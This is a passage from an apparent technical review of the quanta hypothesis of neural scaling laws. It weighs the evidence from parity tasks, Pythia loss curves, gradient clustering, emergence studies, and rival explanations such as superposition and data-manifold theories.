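| The same, α = 0.083 | 84% | 83% |

(The α in *Physics of Skill Learning* is larger by one than the α used here.)

The domino model helps explain why networks in the original parity experiment learned rare problems faster than Michaud and colleagues had predicted. For α = 0.4, their measurements imply that learning time grew roughly as n^1.13, between the domino model's n and their own theory's n^1.4. However, their measured exponent for steps, about 0.45, was higher than either prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam and found that the exponents varied with the settings. They tended to lie between the two predictions for the settings that worked best.

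For language models, the two formulas give nearly the same loss curve, because they nearly coincide when α is as small as 0.083. The timing of individual skills differs more: at that value of α, the thousandth skill takes about 1,770 times as long to reach as the first in the theory of quanta, and 1,000 times as long in the domino model.

Another experiment supports competition as a cause. Networks had to square two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of the examples. Ordinary networks clearly learned to square the first number before the second. Networks that kept separate parameters for the two problems did not show this sequence.

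### Frequency, difficulty and order

The resource model can represent dependence as well, by multiplying a skill's rate of learning by a factor that stays near zero until the network has learned what the skill depends on. In one simulation, the third skill depended on the second and the second on the first. The first was the rarest and the third the most common, so frequency alone would give the order 3, 2, 1. The simulated network learned them in the order 1, 2, 3. (The paper prints 0.01 as the exponent that controls this factor. That value would remove the obstacle almost as soon as learning began, so it is probably a misprint.)

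Such a simulation puts the dependence in by hand, as Nayak and Varshney also do when they define a skill as acquired only after all its prerequisites. Minniti and colleagues instead treat dependence as a matter of degree. They argue that examples that need a quantum push the parameters towards it, while the pushes from all other examples roughly cancel out. The time needed to learn a quantum is then proportional to

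κ/p

where p is the share of examples that need the quantum and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. They illustrate κ with the function x⁸. Learning it directly may be hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can apply the same operation three times. Learning one quantum therefore lowers κ for others, and a strict prerequisite is a case in which κ is prohibitively large until the network has learned something else.

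If κ is the same for every quantum, the formula reduces to the original rule that the network learns the most common quanta first. Minniti and colleagues tested this with 64 independent two-bit parity problems, which should be equally difficult. The correlation between a problem's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, so frequency predicted the order well but not perfectly, even under these favourable conditions.

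They then trained networks on pairs of problems in which the answer to the "parent" is an ingredient of the answer to the "child". The networks learned parents first when child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, but learned most of the children first when child questions were five times as common. By the formula, learning a child directly must therefore have been between 1.1 and five times as hard as learning its parent. The experiment used only three random starting points, but it shows that the order of learning can change with the data even when the problems stay the same, so the order can't be predicted from the tasks' logical prerequisites alone.

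The total loss can still follow a power law when skills depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues suppose that a few basic skills support a much larger number of specialised ones, each of which is rarer. If each further level of specialisation multiplies the number of skills by ten and divides the use of each by 25, frequency falls with rank as r^−1.4, which gives α = 0.4. They make an assumption about levels instead of ranks, but their argument does not show whether real text satisfies it. In their experiments, they imposed the relation themselves. The fitted exponents for parameters were within 6% of the prediction, while those for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

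The argument also assumes that networks learn the most common quanta without leaving gaps. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates what happens if they do. Suppose that a network has learned N quanta, but the first one it has missed has a rank of only about N^ρ, where ρ is less than 1. The missing quantum alone contributes N^(−ρ(α+1)) to the loss, so the loss cannot fall faster than that. In Wang's example, α is 0.6 and ρ is 0.25, so a network with a million quanta would have its first gap near rank 32. The scaling exponent could then be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on what else the network had learned, instead of 0.6. The result is purely mathematical and does not establish that missing prerequisites cause such gaps in language models. If they do, dependence between quanta could make the loss fall more slowly with scale, as well as change the order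 of learning.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting a new ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. Such a forecast can be badly wrong if the ability depends on a rarer skill. Suppose an ability would help with one prediction in 1,000 but requires another skill that the network can learn from only one example in 100,000. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and the two skills are otherwise equally difficult, the forecast would be 1,000 units of training. The network actually needs 100,000 units for the prerequisite and another 1,000 for the ability, so the ability arrives about 100 times later than forecast. It also arrives suddenly, because the network makes no progress on it for the first 99% of that time. If developers added enough text to make the prerequisite 100 times as common, the total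 would fall to about 2,000 units.

To apply this reasoning to a language model, a forecaster would have to know which skills depend on which. The order in which abilities appear is only indirect evidence of this. In the study of composite tasks by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Physics of Skill Learning*), the composite task reached the required accuracy no earlier than either component in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases it came before one component, and in three before both.

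Even the 54 cases do not show that the models needed the components to learn the composites. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 80% of the time, independently, it completes both only 64% of the time. It will therefore pass an 80% threshold on the composite later than on either step, whether or not learning one skill helped it learn another. Showing dependence would require an experiment like the parity ones, in which researchers remove the components from training. The exceptions are more informative. All three composites that came before both of their components involved finding the first letter of a word, which suggests that a model can use an operation inside a larger task before it passes the separate test of that operation.

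The order of learning was nevertheless fairly stable. Across 45 pairs of models, the average correlation between the orders in which they reached 80% accuracy on the tasks was 0.81, even though the models differed in size and training data. Someone who has watched one model learn could therefore make a reasonable guess about the order in another, without a theory of why that order occurs. But the agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score, so it depends on how one decides that a model has acquired an ability.

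Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks that they had left out of the analysis. For each task, they extracted a *function vector*, a summary of the model's internal activity while it performs the task correctly, and then combined the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions missed the true accuracy by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. The method reconstructs a learning curve after the fact, because it needs examples that the model already answers correctly. Using only the curves of simple tasks raised the average error by 13.5 points, so knowing how a model learned simple skills was not enough to predict accurately when it could combine them.

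## Do language models learn in discrete units?

The parity experiments show that networks can learn in discrete steps when researchers build a task out of separate problems. To find out whether ordinary text has a similar structure, Michaud and colleagues used seven models from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens from a public collection called The Pile. The seven models have from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers and back. The researchers recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million held-out tokens.

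### The loss exponent and the entropy of text

For the first six models, the average loss fell approximately as model size to the power −0.083. The largest model did not fit this trend, so Michaud and colleagues left it out. Their exponent is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, α is about 0.083, and how often a quantum is used should fall with its rank to the power −1.083.

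However, the theory's power law is for the reducible loss, while the exponent of 0.083 is for the total loss, which includes the entropy of text. The Chinchilla formula has a separate constant for the entropy, and its exponent for parameters is 0.34. Most of the gap between 0.083 and 0.34 could come from whether the entropy has its own constant. For models with 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives total losses of about 3.30 and 2.13 nats. A power law with no constant that passes through these two values has an exponent of 0.075.

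A constant would also make the total loss level off as models grow, so the largest model's loss would lie above a line fitted to the smaller models. This may be why the seventh Pythia model broke the trend, although Michaud and colleagues do not give a reason. The choice of exponent matters to the theory because halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters if α is 0.083, but only about eight times as many if α is 0.34.

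### Predictions that depend on one quantum or several

In the parity task, a network has either solved a problem or not, so most losses are close to zero or close to one bit. The losses of the Pythia models did not form two such groups. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. This does not rule out quanta, because some quanta may lower the loss by more than others, and some tokens are hard to predict no matter what a model has learned.

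A more direct test is to track the loss on a single token across model sizes. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens stayed high in small models and then dropped at a particular size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They therefore allow for *polygenic* predictions, which depend on several quanta, as well as monogenic ones, which depend on one. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum and conclude that, if the theory is right, most tokens are polygenic.

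Suppose a character in a story flies to the capital of Norway, and the story continues "She landed in". A model that has learned only to expect a place name might give "Oslo" a probability of 1 in 1,000. Learning to expect a capital city might raise this to 1 in 100, and learning that Oslo is the capital of Norway might raise it to 9 in 10. The loss on "Oslo" would fall from 10 bits to 6.6 and then to 0.15, and each drop could come at a different model size.

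The simplest derivation of the power law leaves out polygenic predictions, and *Olmo Hybrid* likewise assumes that every token uses exactly one quantum. But the power law does not need this assumption if the effects of different quanta add up. Each quantum then lowers the average loss by its use frequency times its average effect, regardless of which other quanta affect the same tokens. If the average effects are equal, the remaining loss is still proportional to n^−α.

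In some tasks, such as the paired parities of Minniti and colleagues, how much a quantum reduces the loss depends on what else the network has learned, so use frequencies alone are not enough to predict the loss.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta inside a language model. They used gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on a given token. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the two gradients should be similar for the parameters in that module and close to zero for parameters that neither prediction uses.

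The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model. They chose 10,000 tokens on which its loss was below 0.1 nats, so it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They wanted low-loss tokens because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for predicting it, and because they expected confident predictions to be monogenic more often. They left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because a model can copy these. Such tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them in early experiments.

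Michaud and colleagues then computed the gradient for each token, using only the parameters in the model's attention and feed-forward layers, and measured the angle between every pair of gradients. They used spectral clustering to sort the tokens into groups with similar gradients. This method requires choosing the number of groups in advance, and they chose 400 for their published examples.

Many but not all of the clusters had a recognizable theme. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, although the numbers differed. In most clusters, the predicted token was always the same, but the reason for predicting it was usually consistent too. The researchers also tried the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and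 a third contained nouns that the model could predict from an earlier part of the story.

These examples suggest that gradients carry information about why a model makes a prediction. The examples do not show that the model's skills are discrete, because spectral clustering divides any dataset into as many groups as the researcher requests. The method also places each token in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if predictions are monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their analysis of single tokens suggests it is usually false.

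### Measuring how often the model uses each skill

If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, cluster sizes should follow the power law the theory predicts. Nobody knows the right number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues tried many different numbers and plotted cluster size against rank on logarithmic scales for each. They measured the slope of the envelope, the line along the top of all the curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the loss exponent implies.

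"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimates an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the measured slope of −1.24, which makes it compatible with the expected −1.08. The measured slope corresponds to an α of 0.24, but a margin of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold increase in the number of quanta would leave 91% of the reducible loss if α were 0.04, but only 36% if it were 0.44. The margin also includes −1.34, the slope implied by the Chinchilla exponent, which is slightly closer to the measured value than −1.08 is.

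On a task with a known answer, the method's error was larger than this margin suggests. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on their 500 parity problems and clustered its gradients on 10,000 examples. They measured a slope of about −1.1, but the true slope was −1.4. If the method had the same bias on text, the true slope there would be about −1.5, well away from the prediction. But there is no strong reason to expect the same bias, because a language model's gradients are very different.

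To study the bias further, they replaced the gradients with random vectors grouped into 1,000 artificial skills of known frequency. When the vectors had many dimensions and a lot of noise, the curves had the same sag and sudden drop at the end as those from the language model. The measured slope rose and fell with the true one, but with errors of about 0.2, from which they estimated the uncertainty.

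The sample of 10,000 tokens is also small for the ranks measured. If α is 0.083, the theory implies that a random sample of this size would contain, on average, about five tokens for the quantum of rank 100 and less than half a token for the quantum of rank 1,000. The sample included only tokens that the model predicted well, which would raise these numbers somewhat, but the clusters for the rarest quanta in that range would still be tiny.

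Word frequency could also explain the slope. Zipf's law for words gives a slope of about −1, which this method could hardly distinguish from −1.08. Since most clusters contain predictions of a single token, their sizes may partly reflect how common that token is rather than how often a skill is useful.

Finally, the clusters come from tokens that the smallest model already predicts almost perfectly, so further scaling can remove almost no loss from them. For the theory to explain why larger models improve, the power law must continue among the rarer quanta that the smallest model has not learned, which this analysis could not examine.

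### Comparing the exponents for parameters and data

The theory also predicts how two exponents are related, and researchers can measure both without finding any quanta. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The table compares this prediction with three published fits.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Predicted for data | Measured for data |
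|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Only the original Chinchilla fit has the exponents in the order the theory predicts, with the data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent. Its data exponent is 0.28, which is closer to the predicted 0.25 than to its parameter exponent of 0.34. Some other theories propose that the two exponents are equal. But the refit, which uses data from the same experiments, puts the data exponent slightly above the parameter exponent. According to the refit, using ten times as much data reduces the part of the loss due to limited data to 43% of its earlier value, while the theory predicts 55%.

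Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with exponents from a larger set of published studies on several kinds of deep learning. In one study, most results had a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, as the theory predicts. Overall, they judged the results too messy to support or contradict the theory.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also measured how the loss of the Pythia models fell during training. With α at 0.083, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06. Ten times as many steps reduced the loss to between 87% and 92% of its earlier value, not the predicted 84%. In the parity experiments, however, the loss fell faster than predicted. The Pythia comparison has the same weakness as the one for parameters, because the measured loss includes the entropy of text.

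*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tests a different consequence of the theory of quanta, using models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The theory predicts that a small model with no capacity for more quanta gains little from extra text, while a larger model can still learn from it. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data, so it implies that extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for both models.

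The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens. Larger models benefited more from extra text, as the theory of quanta implies. The researchers then fitted several formulas to the 20 results. One came directly from the theory of quanta, and another, called SoftQ, adds a constant that controls how sharply the main limit changes from parameters to data. The table gives each formula's root-mean-square error in nats. To test how well the formulas predict new results, the researchers fitted them to the results from the three smaller amounts of text and predicted those for 400 million tokens.

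| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predictions for 400 million tokens | Results from another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The formula from the theory of quanta had about half the error of the Chinchilla formula on the study's results and used one fewer constant. This is good evidence that the effects of parameters and data depend on each other. It is weaker evidence for quanta, because a theory in which both resources limit some continuous quantity could lead to the same formula. SoftQ fitted best, but it has an extra constant that does not come from the theory.

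The fits also do not test the relation between the exponents, because the quanta and SoftQ formulas both assume it. For SoftQ, the fitted exponent for data is 0.125, which implies an α of about 0.14. The fitted entropy of text is only 0.31 nats, far below Chinchilla's 1.69. If that were right, a perfect predictor would typically give the correct token a probability of 73%, which is hard to believe for ordinary web text. The formula can describe these 20 models well and still be wrong about the entropy, and therefore about α.

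### Whether scoring makes gradual progress look sudden

A model's benchmark score can jump even when the model is learning gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are correct. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, it succeeds on 3% of questions. At 70% per token it succeeds on 17%, and at 90% on 59%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden gain on the test, whereas a score that gives partial credit, or the loss itself, would show it as steady.

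This objection does not explain the abrupt drops that Michaud and colleagues found for single tokens, because they measured the loss, which has no pass/fail threshold. But the same measurements show that the loss on most tokens falls gradually, which is harder for the theory to explain. Averaging over many questions can hide individual jumps, but each of these curves tracks a single token.

Michaud and colleagues can reply that a gradual curve is the sum of several small jumps from different quanta. This is difficult to test with the Pythia models because they come in only seven sizes, so the curve of a token that depends on ten quanta would look much like that of a token that improves continuously. Enough small steps can also approximate any smooth curve, so a theory that lets each token depend on any number of quanta fits whatever researchers observe.

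Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps. In the January 2026 essay *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*, Michaud worried that polygenic predictions might be "epicycles". Ancient astronomers added epicycles, or extra circles, to the planets' orbits to make an Earth-centred model fit their observations.

To answer this worry, researchers would have to identify a quantum independently of the loss curves and predict which tokens improve when a model learns it. Induction heads are the closest example so far, because Olsson and colleagues could detect them directly and compare their formation with the models' use of context. A similar test for many quanta would provide much stronger evidence than the shapes of the loss curves.

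Minniti and colleagues also point out that a sudden improvement on a task does not show that the network has learned one reusable computation, because it may have learned several parts at once. They therefore looked inside one of their number-writing transformers and tried to recover its quanta from copies saved during training. A model built from the recovered units reproduced much of the transformer's behaviour. This tests for quanta more directly than grouping a finished model's predictions does, but the task is far simpler than general language modelling. For language models, they cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that measuring the loss separately for groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that do not show in the average.

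### Whether chance differences between models create the jumps

The Pythia analysis used only one model of each size, so some abrupt drops may be due to chance. A network's random initial parameters and the order of its training data both affect what it learns. Even if chance produced an abrupt drop on only one token in 10,000, there would be 1,000 such tokens among the 10 million searched.

Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these chance factors. If the average loss on a token across the models fell smoothly, the apparent jump in a single series of models might be noise. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers in this way, and their results show that this test could be misleading. (They are a different group from Zhao and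 colleagues in the experiments on combining skills.)

In one task, the transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 transformers of each size. At many sizes, the transformers formed two separate groups, one that succeeded on many of the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share that succeeded and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success.

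A researcher who trained one network of each size would therefore be likely to see a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. In a second task, which involved counting, one random seed produced an abrupt improvement with size and another an almost linear one. The average rose gradually, but individual networks did not necessarily learn gradually, so researchers need to look at the distribution of results across training runs as well as the average.

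Zhao and colleagues again found two groups when they measured the highest loss on any token in the correct answer, a measure that changes continuously as a network improves, so scoring did not create the groups. They note that even Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found abrupt gains on 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

The experiment also showed a real threshold in network size. One-layer networks never succeeded on the longer sums, however wide they were, although they were perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Successful networks first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. The sudden switch in the most common result came at larger sizes. The size at which a typical model gains an ability can therefore be well above the smallest size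 at which a model can learn it.

Because fully training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

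When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above that level. The larger model did so reliably at only 10%. The smaller model's losses on the questions at 10% also formed two groups, a pattern that a single group would be very unlikely to produce by chance, according to a statistical test (p < 0.001). The training losses of the 80 copies, by contrast, formed one smooth group.

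These results support the idea that a network can have an ability either almost completely or hardly at all. They are less favourable to the theory's second premise, that networks learn the same quanta in the same order. This is particularly clear in another experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two different rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The unicorn that can sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while the other gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Most of the six-layer networks trained on the same mixture of data applied the correct rule perfectly, but some always applied the wrong one.

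The power law could survive this kind of variation. Suppose a network has an even chance of learning each of 1,000 equally useful quanta, independently of the others. It will learn about 500, typically with a difference of only about 16. Networks could therefore have very similar total losses despite having learned different quanta. This is consistent with the single smooth group that Zhao and colleagues found for the training loss, but so is a theory in which everything improves gradually.

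Quanta are supposed to lower the loss on ordinary training text, but the addition and grammar tests used problems that differed from the training examples, and the split in the Qwen experiment mostly depended on whether a model had learned an answer format. Some abilities do appear abruptly, but this does not show that everything a language model knows comes in discrete units.

### Quanta and the features inside a network

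Researchers who study how language models work internally often look for *features*, patterns of activity that represent a property of the text, such as being in French. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. The features in this dictionary differ from quanta, which are pieces of knowledge or computations that improve predictions. An induction head, for example, can copy many words and so work with many features.

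Features could still provide evidence about quanta if they came in a definite number of natural units, but so far the number found depends on the tool. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that features often split when the autoencoder had a larger dictionary. A single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three more specific ones. Gradient clustering has a similar problem because the researcher chooses how many clusters to look for. In both cases, a finer division may reveal real structure or just cut a continuous range into smaller pieces.

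Another Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), found a case in which the underlying structure is continuous. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires keeping track of how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve in the space of its internal activity. Individual features respond to overlapping ranges of positions, so the number of features depends more on how finely the tool divides the curve than on how many things the model has learned.

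This is a problem for counting quanta by counting features, but it does not refute the theory. The ability to count characters could be a single quantum even though the count varies continuously, just as a network can learn addition all at once and then apply it to many numbers. Minniti and colleagues allow for this by placing no restriction on the form of the computation a quantum performs. Studying the finished model cannot show whether it learned to count suddenly or gradually became more precise during training.

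## Other explanations of the same scaling laws

Several rival theories also predict a falling power law, so observing one is not evidence for the theory of quanta over them. Most of these theories don't require discrete skills, and some don't require any power law in the data.

### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network divides its inputs into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Inputs usually vary in far fewer ways than their size suggests. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but if the face only turns and nods, all the photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface in the space of images. In their theory, the dimension d of the surface on which the inputs lie determines the exponent of the scaling law.

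Suppose the network fits a straight-line approximation in each region. Halving the width of the regions cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth, but the network then needs 2^d times as many regions. If the number of regions is proportional to the number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−4/d). With d = 2, four times as many parameters divide the loss by 16. With d = 12, the same improvement takes 4,096 times as many parameters. The exponent is then 0.33, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 would require d to be about 53. More training examples also allow smaller regions, so the exponent for data is 4/d as well.

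Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, points out that 4/d is the minimum exponent, because a network can improve faster on unusually simple functions. So an exponent above 4/d would not refute the theory. Under this theory a network improves gradually everywhere, so any sudden gain in an ability needs a separate explanation.

Kernel theories also describe gradual learning, but in a specific order. A kernel is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar ones. Mathematicians can split the function it has to learn into components, much as they split a sound into waves of different frequencies. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the kernel weights it. Bordelon and colleagues showed in 2020 that the method needs the least data to learn the components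 with the largest eigenvalues.

With D examples, a kernel method typically learns roughly the first D components, and the remaining loss is the combined strength of the rest. If the strength of the component of rank r is proportional to r^−(s+1), this sum falls as D^−s, by the same arithmetic as for quanta. The data exponent in the theory of quanta is smaller, α/(α+1), because each example helps the model learn only one quantum and rare quanta take more examples to appear, whereas every example in a kernel method carries some information about all the components. Bahri and colleagues found the same exponent for parameters as for data in models of this kind.

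Some very wide networks behave like kernel methods, but language models learn their own representations of syntax and meaning during training. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) concludes that theories with a fixed kernel offer limited guidance about language models.

### Clusters of data

Brill's model leads to the theory of quanta under some conditions and to Sharma and Kaplan's theory under others. It arranges all possible inputs on a grid and links two neighbours if the same function gives the right answer for both. Two similar chess positions might be linked, but a chess position and a sonnet would not be. Linked inputs form clusters, and each cluster is a separate subtask. Brill places the links at random, reasoning that a general-purpose learner does not know in advance how the format of its inputs relates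 to the structure of the world.

As in the random graphs of skills, there is a percolation threshold. Below it, the data consist of many separate clusters, and above it one giant cluster dominates. At the threshold, if the grid has at least six dimensions, a cluster's size is inversely proportional to the square of its rank. Larger clusters account for more of the data, so this gives the power law that Michaud and colleagues assume, with α = 1.

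A network still has to fit a function on each cluster. At the threshold, each cluster is a surface of dimension 4. If the functions are easy to fit, the loss depends on how many clusters the network has reached, and the exponents match those of the theory of quanta, 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data. If the functions are hard to fit, Sharma and Kaplan's exponent applies. For a network that fits linear pieces, the parameter exponent on each cluster is 4/4 = 1, which is the boundary between the two cases. Above the threshold, only the giant cluster matters and Sharma and Kaplan's theory applies throughout.

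Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters with a program that predicts each value from its nearest neighbour. The results from 50 random seeds matched the predicted curves well, with no adjustment of the exponents. But Brill gave the program each example's cluster and the distances within it, and fitted a separate scale factor for each cluster. The test therefore supports the mathematics without showing that neural networks find such clusters or that text contains them.

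The predicted data exponent of 0.5 is well above the 0.28 and 0.37 of the two Chinchilla fits. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if every parameter helps the network make finer distinctions, and about 0.39 if only the network's width does. Brill regards these figures as limits for an ideal learner, so a lower measured exponent may just mean that language models could scale more efficiently, which makes the theory difficult to refute. The model also has no mechanism that would bring real data close to the threshold. Brill suggests that people choose datasets near the threshold because data far below it are nearly random and data far above it are too hard to learn.

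### Barriers between algorithms

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) describes training as movement on a graph whose nodes are algorithms that a network could carry out. Each algorithm's *fallibility* is its excess entropy summed over all possible inputs. To reach a better algorithm, the network may have to pass through worse ones, and the time needed to cross such a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

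If high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, the waiting times follow a power law with such a heavy tail that a few very long waits take up most of the training. Crossing n barriers then takes time proportional to n^(1/μ), where μ is a constant below 1. Gokhale assumes that fallibility is proportional to 1/n, so it falls as training time to the power −μ. Measurements on language models suggest that μ is about 0.1. At that value, halving the fallibility requires crossing twice as many barriers, which takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as long.

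In Gokhale's model, the exponent for data is also μ. The theory of quanta likewise gives data and training steps the same exponent, although it starts from different assumptions. The exponent for parameters in Gokhale's model depends on two more constants, so it could have almost any value.

The same graph allows for sudden new abilities. A larger network can represent more algorithms, which adds nodes to the graph, and one new node may complete a path to a much better algorithm. The order of learning is looser than in the theory of quanta, because more useful improvements need to come first only on average. Gokhale borrowed the distribution of barrier heights from the physics of glass and did not measure it in a network. The result depends just as much on the assumption that fallibility is proportional to 1/n, which also has no independent support.

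### More features than dimensions

A network of width w represents each token as a list of w numbers. It can keep at most w features completely separate, but it can store many more if they overlap, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how superposition affects loss in a small model that compresses its input into w numbers and then reconstructs it. The input had up to 10,240 possible features, far more than w.

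When superposition was weak, the model represented the most frequent features and ignored the others. Its loss was the combined frequency of the ignored features, as in the theory of quanta. If the frequency of the r-th most frequent feature was proportional to r^−(α+1), the loss fell approximately as w^−α. The loss did not follow a power law when the frequencies declined exponentially or linearly.

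When superposition was strong, the model represented all the features, and its errors came from overlaps between their directions. The average squared overlap between two random directions in w dimensions is 1/w, so doubling the width halves it. The loss was therefore nearly inversely proportional to width for all three kinds of frequency distribution, and fell faster only when the frequencies declined very steeply. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that unequal frequencies still affect the size of the loss in such models, because the representation adapts to them.

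Liu, Liu and Gore also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition. They fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. Brill estimates that width grew as N^0.387 in the Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters. The width exponent therefore corresponds to 0.35 for parameters, very close to the 0.34 fitted in the Chinchilla formula.

This is a serious challenge to the theory of quanta, in which α has to be estimated from the loss curve or from uncertain clusters. In the strong regime, widening a network reduces interference between its existing features rather than adding new ones, so progress on each feature is gradual. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the measurements treat tokens as features and concern the layer that turns a model's internal state into predictions, so they do not establish what drives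 the loss in the rest of the network. The theory also explains only the effect of width, so another theory is needed to explain the effect of data.

### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two properties of language. The first is how much extra context helps. As a perfect predictor sees more of the preceding text, its uncertainty about the next token approaches a floor, and the gap shrinks as n^−a, where n is the number of tokens it can see. The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. They find that its strength falls approximately as n^−b. (In their notation, a is γ and b is β.)

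A finite amount of text contains chance patterns as well as real ones. With D tokens, the chance patterns have a strength of about 1/√D, and a model can detect a real connection only if it is stronger than that. The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2b)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss falls as

D^(−a/(2b))

For example, if b were 1, a model would need four times as much text to use context from twice as far back. For TinyStories, where the measured a is 0.325, the exponent would be 0.16, and ten times as much text would reduce the excess loss to 69% of its previous value.

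Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, for which a was 0.265. They report very good agreement between the predicted and measured exponents, with no adjustable constants. They also measured the loss separately for each context length. When rescaled by a and b, these very different curves approximately coincided, which is a more demanding test than matching a single slope.

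The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Counting long sequences directly is impossible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the value of a from the losses of their best-trained models at different context lengths. The agreement is still informative because they did not use how the loss changes with the amount of data. However, the agreement covers two fairly small collections of text, and the theory assumes that models learn short-range patterns quickly, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks.

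*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law for words and derives Heaps' law, by which the number of different words grows as a power of the length of a text. With further assumptions, it then derives Hilberg's hypothesis, a power law for the total unpredictability of a long passage, and from that the scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues also use a form of Hilberg's hypothesis. Neither derivation assumes that a network learns in discrete steps.

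Power-law scaling may not require a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Barkeshli and colleagues observed this scaling on random walks on graphs and other artificial data with no explicit power law.

### Board positions as a test case

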